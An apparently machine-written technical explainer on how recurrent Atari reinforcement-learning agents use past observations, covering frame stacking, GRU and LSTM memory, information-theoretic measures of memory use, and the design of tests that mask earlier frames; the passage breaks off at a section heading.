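# Testing how recurrent Atari agents depend on past observations

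## How Atari agents see and remember the game

Atari agents are programs that learn to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Researchers train them by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a reward whenever the score rises, and learns to favour the actions that earned more. Usually the agent receives only the picture on the screen, and a single picture can leave out information it needs. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, one image shows the positions of the paddles and the ball but not the ball's velocity. Hausknecht and Stone point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) that an agent needs to know the ball's direction of travel to choose the best place for its paddle. The same problem arises in Frostbite, where the player has to jump across drifting icebergs.

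There are two common remedies. The agent can receive several recent images at once, which show the ball in successive positions, or it can carry a memory from one moment to the next. Many agents do both, which makes it hard to tell what past information they use.

### Policy, return and partial observability

At each step $t$, an agent receives an observation $o_t$, the processed screen image, and picks an action $a_t$, such as a joystick movement. It then receives a reward $r_{t+1}$ and the next observation. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps the information available at a step to a probability for each possible action.

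The return is the total reward over an episode, which in Atari is one play-through and usually ends with the player's last life. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, reviewed how researchers use the standard Atari test suite, and they take this plain sum, the game score, as the primary measure of performance. During training most agents maximise something slightly different, the discounted return

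$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that comes 69 steps later counts for about half. The value function $v_\pi$ gives the discounted return that the agent can expect on average from a given situation if it goes on following $\pi$, and many agents include a network that estimates it.

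That estimate and the score are different quantities. Machado and colleagues report that agents tend to reach higher scores when they train on the discounted sum, even though researchers then judge them on the undiscounted one. The estimate and the score can also be on different scales. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), the model for many later Atari agents. During training, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so an agent trained this way learns nothing about the difference between a small reward and a large one.

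A description of the game has the Markov property if adding earlier information would not improve predictions of what comes next. The console's 128 bytes of working memory are such a description, but the agent receives the screen instead, and many different memory contents produce the same screen. For example, two games of Pong can show identical images while the ball is moving left in one and right in the other. A policy that depends only on the current screen, $o_t$, must treat both situations the same way. A task like this, in which the observation leaves out some of what determines the future, is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

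Mnih and colleagues start by treating the whole sequence of observations and actions so far as the state, which works in theory. But the sequence grows at every step and their network needs a fixed-size input, so the agent has to compress the past. A frame stack does this crudely, by keeping only the latest images, while a recurrent network learns a running summary.

### Frame skipping and the four-frame stack

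The emulator, software that imitates the console, produces 60 colour images a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Mnih and colleagues converted them to greyscale, then shrank and cropped them to 84 by 84 pixels. They also let the agent choose an action only on every fourth image and repeated its last action in between. This frame skipping lets an agent play roughly four times as many games for the same computation.

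Frame skipping can also hide objects. In Space Invaders the lasers blink, and with a skip of four they disappeared from the agent's input, so the team used a skip of three for that game. Frame pooling is a more general fix, which merges two successive emulator images into one. Many Atari games draw an object only on every other image, because 1970s television screens glowed long enough to cover the gap. Machado and colleagues call this flicker the most benign form of partial observability in the suite.

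A frame in the agent's input differs from an image from the emulator, which matters when measuring how far back an agent can look. The frame stack joins the last four frames into a single input, $o_{t-3:t}$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the stack as short-term memory without a recurrent model, and explains that one frame gives position and several give approximate velocity.

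*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives the figures for a typical set-up. The agent acts on every fourth emulator image, and each frame is the pixel-by-pixel maximum of the last two images. The network receives four frames, so its input spans 16 emulator images, though only eight of them contribute to it. At 60 images a second, that span is a little over a quarter of a second of play, while a game can last 27,000 steps, or half an hour. Zeros replace the missing frames during the first three steps, so an agent trained this way has seen blank frames, but only at the very start of a game.

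### One step of a recurrent network

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, the recurrent state $h_t$, from each step to the next. In an Atari agent, convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images, first reduce the input to a list of features $x_t$. The simplest recurrent layer then computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}),$$

where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights that the network learns in training, and $\tanh$ squeezes every entry to between −1 and 1. The old state and the new input both enter, so $h_t$ can hold something about any earlier frame. But the layer rewrites the whole vector at every step, and a detail from long ago has to survive each rewriting.

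Most recurrent agents use gates to protect what they store. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, set out the two usual designs. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has a reset gate $\rho_t$ and an update gate $z_t$:

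$$\rho_t = \sigma(W_\rho x_t + U_\rho h_{t-1}), \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}),$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(\rho_t \odot h_{t-1})\big),$$

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \big(\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network first computes both gates, then forms a candidate state $\tilde h_t$ from the new input and whatever part of the old state the reset gate lets through. When $\rho_t$ is near 0, it computes the candidate as if the new input were the first in the sequence. Finally, it moves each entry of the old state towards the candidate by the fraction in the update gate, which mixes the two in the proportions $1 - z_t$ and $z_t$.

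Suppose, for simplicity, that one entry of $h_t$ encodes the ball's horizontal direction. While the ball flies straight, an update gate near 0 leaves the entry nearly unchanged. When the ball hits a paddle, a gate near 1 overwrites the entry. The gate's value determines how long an entry lasts: about 6 per cent of the old value remains after four steps with the gate held at 0.5, and about 37 per cent remains after a hundred steps with it held at 0.01.

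The long short-term memory, or LSTM, is an older design with two vectors, a memory cell $c_t$ and an output $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = g_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ scales the cell's old contents, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new candidate $\tilde c_t$, and the output gate $g_t$ controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. An LSTM sets how much to keep and how much to write separately, whereas in a GRU the two proportions add up to 1, so it can write more only by keeping less. The recurrent state of an LSTM is the pair $(c_t, h_t)$, so an experimenter has to clear both to erase its memory.

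The LSTM and GRU both add new content to old, whereas the simple layer replaces the old content. According to Chung and colleagues, this lets a stored feature last for many steps and gives the error signal a shorter path back to the moment that caused it during training. How much the gates help depends on the data. On one set of raw speech recordings, the average error (the negative log-probability, where lower is better) was 6.44 for the simple layer, 3.59 for the GRU and 2.70 for the LSTM. On four collections of music, the three had similar errors.

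The stack and the recurrent state differ most in how far back they can reach. A frame leaves a four-frame stack after four steps, whatever it showed, while a recurrent state can in principle hold a fact from the first second of a game until the last. In practice, the recurrent state is more limited. The LSTM of Hausknecht and Stone has 512 units, compared with 28,224 pixel values in a four-frame stack, so it can keep only some of the information in the frames. They also trained it on ten-step stretches, each starting with the recurrent state at zero, and they acknowledge that this makes it harder to learn anything that spans a longer time.

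Whether remembering further back helps depends on the game. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a set of Atari-like games and sorted them by how much of the past the reward depends on. In their version of Breakout, the ball disappears from view, but a constant number of recent steps is enough, so a frame stack can solve it. In their MineSweeper, the necessary history grows with the length of the game, so no fixed-size stack is sufficient.

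### Why agents use both, and how much is left to remember

The reason to combine frame stacking with recurrence is that the stack supplies motion directly, which leaves the recurrent state free for older information. With a single frame, the convolutional layers cannot detect velocity, so the recurrent layer has to work it out from successive inputs. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied an agent with a GRU and a four-frame stack in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and asked whether the stack is redundant once the network is recurrent. The combination is common, but *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) describes a recurrent agent that takes its frames one at a time.

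But few Atari games may require an agent to remember anything older than the last four frames. Hausknecht and Stone considered the 49 games used to evaluate DQN and could not identify one that remains partially observable given those frames. They give Blackjack, where the dealer's cards are face down, as an Atari game that certainly does, but the emulator does not support it. *Regret Minimization for Partially Observable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly uses Atari as its example of "nearly fully observable" environments. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) reports that many of the games count as fully observable with a four-frame stack, with Solaris among the exceptions.

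This judgement about the games is fairly informal, and failing to find a counterexample among 49 games does not prove that four frames always suffice. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) provides a more practical criterion, under which an environment is memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less. In one of its examples, the least informative version of a game shows only whether the last shot hit, while a richer version lists every earlier hit and miss. If four Atari frames already contain nearly everything that matters, agents with more information will do only slightly better, and a long memory can add little to the score.

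Recurrent agents have nonetheless done very well on Atari, but their better scores are weak evidence that they remember anything useful. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues report in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that their recurrent agent R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a suite of 57 games. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* notes that in certain games recurrent policies beat feedforward ones, which have no recurrent state and receive only four frames. But R2D2 also came with an improved training procedure, and Wang and colleagues point to cases where adding a memory raises scores even in fully observable tasks, perhaps only because the network then has more parameters.

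An agent can get a good score without using the screen. In the original Atari test suite, a given sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues exploited this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence and repeats it. In the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN. These scores did not reveal that the Brute was repeating a fixed sequence. That became clear when the researchers changed the environment so that, at each time step, it had a 25 per cent probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the agent's chosen one. The Brute's score fell to 308 points, while DQN still scored 3,123.

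Similarly, an agent can have a recurrent state without its policy relying on it, and an agent with four frames in its input may in practice use only two. How can researchers find out which parts of the past a trained agent uses, and how much those parts contribute to its score?

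## What it means for a policy to depend on the past

Saying that an agent depends on past observations can mean three things. In the definitions below, $J$ is the expected return, and the history is everything that came before the current frame $o_t$.

- Task dependence: the best policy with access to the history earns a higher $J$ than the best policy with access to $o_t$ alone.
- Action dependence: the trained policy gives its actions different probabilities after different histories that end in the same $o_t$.
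- Return dependence: the trained policy's $J$ falls when an experimenter takes some of the history away and leaves everything else as it was.

Task dependence is a property of the game, while action dependence describes how one trained policy plays it. Return dependence also involves the experimenter's choice of what to remove and what to replace it with. Each of the three can hold without the other two, so a fall in score, for example, does not show that the game requires memory.

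### One kind of dependence without the others

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simple task with strong task dependence, the Passive T-Maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it observes which of two goals at the far end is the right one. It then walks to the junction and must turn towards that goal. The best policy with memory earns a return of 1.0, while the best policy without memory walks to the junction and guesses, for an expected return of 0.5. This memoryless policy has neither action dependence nor return dependence, because its actions ignore the history and removing the history doesn't lower its return.

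A recurrent state does not guarantee a better result. In the same maze, LSTM agents began to fail when they had to remember the goal for 250 steps, and scored below the memoryless policy. Agents with a Transformer, a network that can access earlier inputs at every step, still succeeded at 1,500 steps.

When the current observation is sufficient, an agent's actions can depend on past observations even if its return does not. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, earlier observations add almost nothing. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, trained several recurrent agents on it and calculated how sensitive their outputs were to small changes in each earlier observation. The GRU agent's outputs were sensitive to past observations, with an average look-back of 1.9 steps. But the agent still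 achieved its best return when the researchers rebuilt its recurrent state at every step from the current observation alone.

This average measures how far back the influence comes from, but not how strong it is compared with the current observation's influence, so the GRU may have depended only slightly on past observations. The average is also unreliable as a count of steps. On a task where agents only had to repeat the observation from one step earlier, it was between 8 and 12 steps.

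Wang and colleagues found something similar in the fully observable versions of their Atari-like games, where the current screen contains everything relevant. They measured how sensitive an agent's value estimates late in an episode were to each earlier screen. For all seven memory designs they tried, the estimates were sensitive to screens from across the whole episode. This is weaker evidence that the agent's actions depend on the past, because the estimates for all the actions can rise or fall together without changing which action is best.

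It is easy to construct a case of return dependence without the other two. Suppose a network calculates where to move the paddle from the current frame and a constant, which it takes from the brightness of a wall in an older frame. The wall always looks the same in normal play, so the action varies only with the current frame. If an experimenter blanks the older frame, the constant changes and the paddle goes to the wrong place.

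Something like this may have happened in CartPole. Two newer sequence models, LEM and LinOSS, earned lower returns when given only the current observation, although the task hardly requires more. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this is probably because the agents had trained with a full history, so the truncated one was unfamiliar.

Taking the past away can also raise the return. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) discusses driving agents trained to copy recorded drivers. Agents with access to the history predicted held-out recordings better but drove worse. The paper also created a version of this problem in Atari by printing the agent's previous action on the screen as a number. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also identifies the previous action as the source of the problem. An expert often repeats an action for many steps,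 so an imitator that can infer the last action can match the recordings well just by repeating it. These agents learned by imitation, not from rewards, but they show that a policy can depend heavily on the past and perform worse as a result.

### Measuring action dependence in bits

*Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) proposes a way to measure action dependence from recordings of an agent's play. The method needs no access to the network, so in principle it would also work for a human or animal player.

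It uses mutual information. $I(a;b)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing $b$ reduces the uncertainty about $a$, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional version, $I(a;b \mid c)$, is the further reduction that $b$ brings when $c$ is already known. Let $z_t = (o_t, a_t, r_t)$ be the record of one step, made up of the frame, the action and the reward that followed. Dann and colleagues define

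$$M_0 = I(a_t; o_t), \qquad M_1 = I(a_t; z_{t-1} \mid o_t), \qquad M_2 = I(a_t; z_{t-2} \mid o_t, z_{t-1}),$$

and so on, back to the first step. $M_0$ is the information that the current frame gives about the action, which requires no memory. Each later term is what one more step of history adds to everything more recent. Together, the terms from $M_1$ onwards add up to

$$I(a_t; z_{1:t-1} \mid o_t),$$

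the total information that the history provides about the action beyond the current frame. If this total is zero at every step, the policy has no action dependence in the play that the researchers recorded.

To illustrate these terms, suppose a ball moves one column left or right at every step on a wide screen that wraps around at the sides. A fair coin flip sets its direction at the start, independently of its position, and the direction never changes. One frame shows only the ball's position, so it takes two successive frames to determine its direction. The policy always moves the paddle in the direction the ball is moving. For simplicity, the history contains only frames, not past actions or rewards.

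Writing $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty in bits, the first three terms are

$$M_0 = H(a_t) - H(a_t \mid o_t) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

$$M_1 = H(a_t \mid o_t) - H(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}) = 1 - 0 = 1,$$

$$M_2 = H(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}) - H(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, o_{t-2}) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

The current frame alone gives no information about the action, because the ball is equally likely to be moving either way. The current and previous frames together determine the action, so older frames add no further information.

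It would be wrong to conclude from $M_0 = 0$ that the policy can do without the current frame. The previous frame alone is no better, and the whole bit comes from comparing the two. It would also be wrong to conclude from $M_2 = 0$ that the oldest frame is useless. Suppose that $o_{t-1}$ is missing. The ball has then moved two columns between $o_{t-2}$ and $o_t$, which reveals its direction just as well:

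$$I(a_t; o_{t-2} \mid o_t) = H(a_t \mid o_t) - H(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-2}) = 1 - 0 = 1.$$

$M_2$ is zero only because the calculation takes the newer of the two older frames first and attributes to it everything they have in common. Whether a particular network could switch to the oldest frame depends on what it learned. The same overlap complicates tests that blank frames one at a time.

### From bits to memory capacity

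The terms also give a minimum for the memory that any agent with the same behaviour must have. Dann and colleagues describe memory in a very general way, as something that can be in one of $K$ states. After each step, a fixed rule $g$ sets the new state $y_t$ from the old state and the record of that step:

$$y_t = g(t, z_t, y_{t-1}).$$

A policy $\pi$ can run on $K$ memory states if some rule for updating the memory makes the current frame and memory state as informative about the next action as the current frame and full history. The policy's memory capacity $\mathcal{C}(\pi)$ is the smallest such $K$. A recurrent network is one such memory, with an enormous number of possible states.

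Their result is that, at every step $t$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} M_i \le \log_2 \mathcal{C}(\pi).$$

Given the current frame, the history can affect the action only through the memory state. The history therefore cannot provide more information about the action than the memory state contains, which is at most $\log_2 K$ bits for a memory with $K$ states. In the ball example the sum is 1 bit, so any agent that plays this way needs at least two memory states.

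The true requirement can be higher, because the sum covers only what the agent needs for its current action. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. While it waits, its action is the same whatever it saw, so the history provides 0 bits about the action. But the robot must remember 2 bits, one for the grasp and one for the slot. Each later decision uses only one of them, so the Memory Lens bound would never exceed 1 bit, or two states, when the robot needs four.

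Averaging over a whole game can also hide brief but important uses of memory. If an agent needs one remembered bit on one step in a hundred, and the screen shows when that step occurs, the average is only 0.01 bits. Dann and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if researchers restrict the calculation to situations they can identify from the history and the current frame. In this example, restricting it to the steps where the memory matters would give 1 bit.

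### DQN's use of its four frames

Dann and colleagues applied the method to DQN agents on 49 Atari games. They trained one policy per game for 50 million steps, with the usual four-frame input, and recorded 10,000 episodes from each policy, with at most 10,000 steps per episode. The policies chose a random action 5 per cent of the time. Because the input holds only the current frame and three older ones, the researchers estimated $M_0$ to $M_3$, pooling the steps from all episodes.

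The estimates come from counting how often each value occurs, with a correction for limited data. Sequences of several screens recur less often than single screens, so the terms for older frames are the hardest to estimate. Chance alone can make a term positive, so the team used a permutation test. They replaced the recorded actions with random ones, drawn according to how often the policy chose each action overall, and recalculated the term. They repeated this 100 times and counted the original estimate as significant if it reached the 95th percentile of the results.

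A weakness of this test is that the random actions are unrelated to the current frame as well as to the history, so the comparison is with an agent that ignores the screen altogether. A closer comparison would draw each action from those the policy takes on the same current frame, which would remove only the dependence on the past.

The games differed sharply in how much the older frames added. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) counts eight games in which the Memory Lens study identified a use of memory. It compares this list with a much cruder measure from another set of DQN agents, the average size of the first-layer weights on the three older frames divided by the average size of those on the current frame. Among the games that both studies covered, three of the four with the highest ratios were on the list of eight, as were six of the top twelve, where chance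 would give about two. Two quite different methods therefore identify many of the same games, so the differences between games are less likely to be an accident of one estimator or one training run.

Only eight games stand out, which is still surprising because motion should matter wherever there is a ball or a moving enemy. Perhaps the current screen is often enough to infer the motion. If the ball always travels right in the upper half of the screen and left in the lower half, its height reveals its direction, and the older frames add nothing to a prediction of the action. Such regularities are plausible in the original Atari suite, where the same actions always lead to the same outcome. A network could then be constantly using its older frames to infer motion while $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ stayed at zero.

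### How far back a policy or a task reaches

Memory Lens measures an amount of information, whereas Ni and colleagues measure how far back a policy's dependence on the past extends. They define the policy context length as the number of recent observations that the policy takes as input, which is four for DQN and unlimited for a recurrent agent. The policy memory length, $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi)$, is the smallest $n$ for which the rest of the history does not affect the choice of action once the last $n$ observations and the actions between them are known. The current observation counts as one of the $n$, so a policy that uses only the current frame has a memory length of 1, and the ball-following policy has a memory length of 2.

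This is a definition of action dependence, and it is consistent with the Memory Lens terms. If a policy's memory length is $n$, then $M_n$ and all the terms for older steps are zero. But memory length does not measure how strongly the policy depends on the past. A policy that uses the first frame of the game once in a thousand steps has the same memory length as one that uses it constantly.

For task dependence, Ni and colleagues define two further lengths. The reward memory length is how much recent history it takes to predict the next reward as well as the full history would, and the transition memory length is the same for the next observation. They prove that, among the optimal policies for a task, the one with the shortest memory satisfies

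$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}).$$

This lets researchers set an upper bound on the memory a task requires without training an agent, but the bound can be far too high. In the Repeat First task, the agent has to keep reporting the first value it saw, for up to 831 steps. The reward depends on the first observation throughout, but Ni and colleagues put the necessary policy memory length at only 2, presumably because the agent can look at its own last answer and repeat it.

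The theorem applies to optimal policies, but trained agents can depend on the past less or more than they need to. The LSTM agents in the long T-Maze remembered too little, while the GRU agent in CartPole was sensitive to observations it didn't need.

An early event can also affect the return even if the agent doesn't need to remember it. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, a short account of the same research from the Montreal AI institute Mila, illustrates this with two people opening a safe. Alice recalls a passcode she set a month ago, so her action depends on an old observation. Bob picked up a key a month ago and has been able to see it ever since. Picking it up was essential to the reward, but he can open the safe using only what he sees now. Similarly, an Atari agent that collected an item early in the game doesn't need to remember collecting it if the item stays visible on the screen.

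*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) distinguishes short-term from long-term memory by comparing the agent's context length $K$, the number of steps it can process at once, with the correlation horizon $\xi$, roughly the number of steps between an event and the decision that depends on it. The agent uses short-term memory if $\xi \le K$ and long-term memory if $\xi > K$. The paper also uses a distinction from cognitive science between declarative memory, which carries facts within a single episode, and procedural memory, which carries skills across episodes or environments. The tests on Atari agents described here concern only memory within an episode.

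Whether memory counts as short-term or long-term depends on the agent as well as the game. A recurrent network that takes one frame at a time has $K = 1$, so it uses long-term memory if it acts on something it saw three frames ago. An agent with a four-frame stack would need only short-term memory to act on the same fact, because that frame is still in its input. The horizon describes how the task depends on the past, and the scheme is meant to match tasks to claims about agents. To show that an agent has long-term memory, researchers need a task whose horizon exceeds the agent's context, because otherwise the agent can succeed using its input alone. An Atari game therefore cannot reveal long-term memory in an agent with a four-frame stack if those four frames are enough to play it well.

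*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* also considers how much a task depends on the past, but in score points instead of time steps. Its criterion, memory improvability, uses the gap in score between an agent without memory and one with perfect memory to show how much a better memory could raise the score. The gap does not show whether a particular trained agent has achieved any of that improvement, or how that agent would play if part of its history were removed.

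### Why recordings cannot replace an intervention

None of these definitions measures return dependence, and no amount of recorded normal play can establish it. In the ball example, one network might compare $o_t$ with $o_{t-1}$, and another might compare $o_t$ with $o_{t-2}$. Both always move the paddle in the direction of the ball, so their recordings are identical, with $M_1 = 1$ and $M_2 = 0$ for both. If an experimenter blanks $o_{t-1}$, the first network can no longer tell which way the ball is moving, but the second plays on as before. The terms $M_1$ and $M_2$ describe which frames predict the action, and these may not be the frames that the network uses.

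A recording also contains only the situations that came up during play. DQN receives blank frames only in the first few steps of a game, so its recordings don't show what it does when a frame goes blank mid-rally. Two policies can choose the same actions for every history that occurs in normal play and still respond quite differently to other histories.

Even a perfect measure of how much actions depend on the past would not show how that dependence affects the score. In the T-Maze, remembering one bit and using it at a single junction raises the expected return from 0.5 to 1.0. While the ball is at the far end of the table, a Pong agent might move its paddle up or down according to what it saw earlier. This dependence could amount to a full bit at every step and make no difference to the score.

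Dann and colleagues call their setting passive and suggest manipulating the agent's observations and rewards as a next step. They propose training a second agent to find the manipulations that make the first use the most memory. They wanted a better estimate of how much memory a policy uses, but an experimenter who changes the observations can also let the game continue and record how the score changes.

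## How tests that alter past observations are designed

To measure return dependence, an experimenter lets a trained agent play as usual, lets it play again with some of its past altered, and compares the scores. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of the unaltered agent and $J(\pi^{I})$ is the expected return of the same agent under an intervention $I$, the effect of the intervention is

$$\Delta(I) = J(\pi) - J(\pi^{I}).$$

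A positive value means that the intervention costs the agent points. Experimenters usually estimate both terms by averaging the game score over many episodes.

Differences in points are hard to compare across games. A loss of 20 points is almost half the possible range in Pong, where final scores run from −21 to 21, but very little in Seaquest, where agents score more than a thousand. For some of their tests, Shi and colleagues therefore divide the altered agent's return by the original return, so that 1 means no change. But this ratio makes little sense when the original score is close to zero or negative, as it can be in Pong.

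$\Delta$ also depends on what the experimenter alters, what replaces it, how long the alteration lasts, and whether the agent can adapt to it. The same agent can appear to depend heavily on the past under one set of choices and not at all under another.

### What to alter

An experimenter can alter one slot of the frame stack, a whole observation wherever it appears, or the recurrent state. Shi and colleagues alter slots, which they number from 1 (the oldest frame) to 4 (the newest), so their scheme "34" masks part of the two newest frames.

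Altering one slot at a time can miss frames that duplicate each other, like the two older frames in the ball example. If a network can use either of them, masking just one has no effect, even though the network needs at least one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) addresses this by testing every combination of masked and visible frames. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Here it is the average gain from revealing a frame, taken over all the orders in which the frames could be revealed. For such a network, the current frame gets two thirds of the credit and each older frame gets one sixth, whereas masking one frame at a time would give the older frames none. This method requires more tests, since a four-frame stack has 16 combinations.

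Altering the recurrent state removes information from many frames at once, but an agent can also store information outside its network. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, tested this in a T-maze where a patch of grass or sand at the start indicated the correct end. An agent with an LSTM and an agent with no internal memory both reached the correct end at least 97 per cent of the time. The agent without memory walked along the wall on the correct side and used its position to decide where to turn.

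The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway through. The LSTM agent still reached the correct end in 99.6 per cent of runs. The other agent did so in 10.7 per cent of runs after one cue and 0.4 per cent after the other cue. An Atari agent might similarly store what it saw earlier in the position of its paddle or ship. Clearing its recurrent state would not reveal this, so the experimenter would have to move the paddle or ship.

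### What to put in its place

A network with a fixed input size needs numbers in every slot, so an experimenter who wants to remove a frame must replace it with something, most obviously a blank frame. Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to treat a fixed placeholder as missing information unless it was trained to do so. It may instead respond as if the screen had gone black.

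A blank patch within a frame causes another problem, because it adds edges that were not there before. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, give the example of a grey square that makes an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They use a blur instead. If $M$ is a mask with values near 1 around the chosen spot and near 0 elsewhere, the altered frame is

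$$o_t' = o_t \odot (1 - M) + \mathrm{blur}(o_t) \odot M.$$

In Pong, smearing the ball makes its position less certain. This adds little that is new, but it also removes less, since the smear still shows roughly where the ball is. Random noise has the advantage that the experimenter can increase it gradually.

Repeating a neighbouring frame gives the network a natural image, but two identical frames in a row indicate that nothing moved, so the network receives false information about velocity when it should receive none. A frame from another episode is also a real image, but it may show the ball on the far side of the screen from where it was one step earlier.

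Beechey and colleagues distinguish two ways to draw such substitutes. Let $v$ be the frames left visible and $H$ the hidden ones. The agent's average probability of choosing action $a$ is then one of

$$\text{marginal: } \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid v, H)\big], \qquad \text{conditional: } \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid v, H) \,\big|\, V = v\big].$$

The marginal version draws the hidden frames from any moment of play, which can produce impossible combinations. The conditional version keeps the whole stack plausible by drawing them only from moments when the visible frames looked the same, but it can assign importance to a frame that the network ignores. If a network's output depends only on frame A, and frame B usually resembles A, then revealing B narrows down what A could be. The conditional version therefore assigns B some importance, while the marginal version assigns it none.

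An experimenter has reason to prefer marginal substitutes for testing which frames enter the network's calculation, even though they produce strange stacks of frames. Conditional substitutes are better for finding out what information the frames carry, but they are hard to obtain in Atari. Exactly the same three frames seldom recur, so conditional substitutes would probably have to come from a model that generates frames.

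### How long the alteration lasts

An alteration can last for one step, for a stretch of play or for the whole episode. The stack shifts at every step, so masking one slot throughout an episode hides a different frame each time instead of removing a particular frame from the agent's past. The table shows the frame numbers in a four-frame stack while an experimenter masks slot 3.

| Step | Slot 1 (oldest) | Slot 2 | Slot 3 (masked) | Slot 4 (newest) |
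|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 8 | hidden: 9 | **10** |
| 11 | 8 | 9 | hidden: **10** | 11 |
| 12 | 9 | **10** | hidden: 11 | 12 |
| 13 | **10** | 11 | hidden: 12 | 13 |

Frame 10 is missing only at step 11. The agent receives it in slot 4 at step 10, then again in slot 2 at step 12 and slot 1 at step 13. By step 11, a recurrent agent may already have stored what it needs from frame 10 in its recurrent state. The mask only prevents the agent from comparing the newest frame with the one just before it in the same input, so a score that doesn't drop does not show that the agent can play without frame 10.

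Fully masking the newest slots delays the agent's view of the game. Masking slot 4 makes every frame arrive one step late, and masking slots 2, 3 and 4 makes it arrive three steps late, which is a fifth of a second at the usual frame skip of four. A lower score may then come from slow reactions as much as from lost history. Masking slots 1, 2 and 3 instead leaves each frame visible only once, when it is new, so the agent can detect motion only through its recurrent state.

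To remove frame 10 completely, the test has to mask it at every step where it appears in the stack: slot 4 at step 10, slot 3 at step 11, slot 2 at step 12 and slot 1 at step 13. Neither the stack nor the recurrent state then ever contains that frame. However, frames 9 and 11 usually show almost the same scene, so hiding an event that lasts for several frames requires masking all of them.

### The same agent or a new one

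A fixed-agent test changes a trained network's input or recurrent state but leaves the network itself unchanged. A retrained-agent test trains new agents with less access to the past, which lets them learn other ways to play. Shi and colleagues did both, first masking slots in a trained agent and then training agents on shorter stacks.

Testing a fixed agent and retraining a new one without the older frame can give different results. The network that takes a constant from the brightness of a wall fails when the older frame goes blank, but a new agent trained without that frame could play just as well. The fixed-agent test measures what this particular network depends on, while the retrained-agent test comes closer to measuring what the game requires. Beechey and colleagues object to using retraining to explain an existing agent, because the new policy solves a different optimisation problem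 and may never settle on a good solution with only part of the information.

They propose a compromise policy based on the conditional average above. For each action, it averages the original agent's probabilities across all moments that look the same in the visible frames. They prove that, among policies that use only the visible frames, this one is closest to the original in mean squared error. It needs no retraining and gives the network no unfamiliar inputs, but it requires matching moments, which are hard to find.

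Retraining also introduces differences that have nothing to do with access to the past. Wang and colleagues separate some of them by training agents on two versions of each of their Atari-like games, one fully observable and one partially observable. Their Observability Gap is the return of an agent with memory in the full version minus the return of the same design in the partial version. Their Memory Bias is the return with memory minus the return without it, both in the full version. It follows that

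$$J_{\text{memory, partial}} = J_{\text{no memory, full}} + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}.$$

Two memory designs, a Gated Delta Net and a simplified GRU, had nearly identical returns in the partially observable games (0.469 and 0.471), which hid two differences between them. The Gated Delta Net's gap was 0.090 smaller, so it was better at recovering the hidden information. But its bias was 0.091 more negative, so having the memory hurt its performance more.

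### Action, value estimate or return

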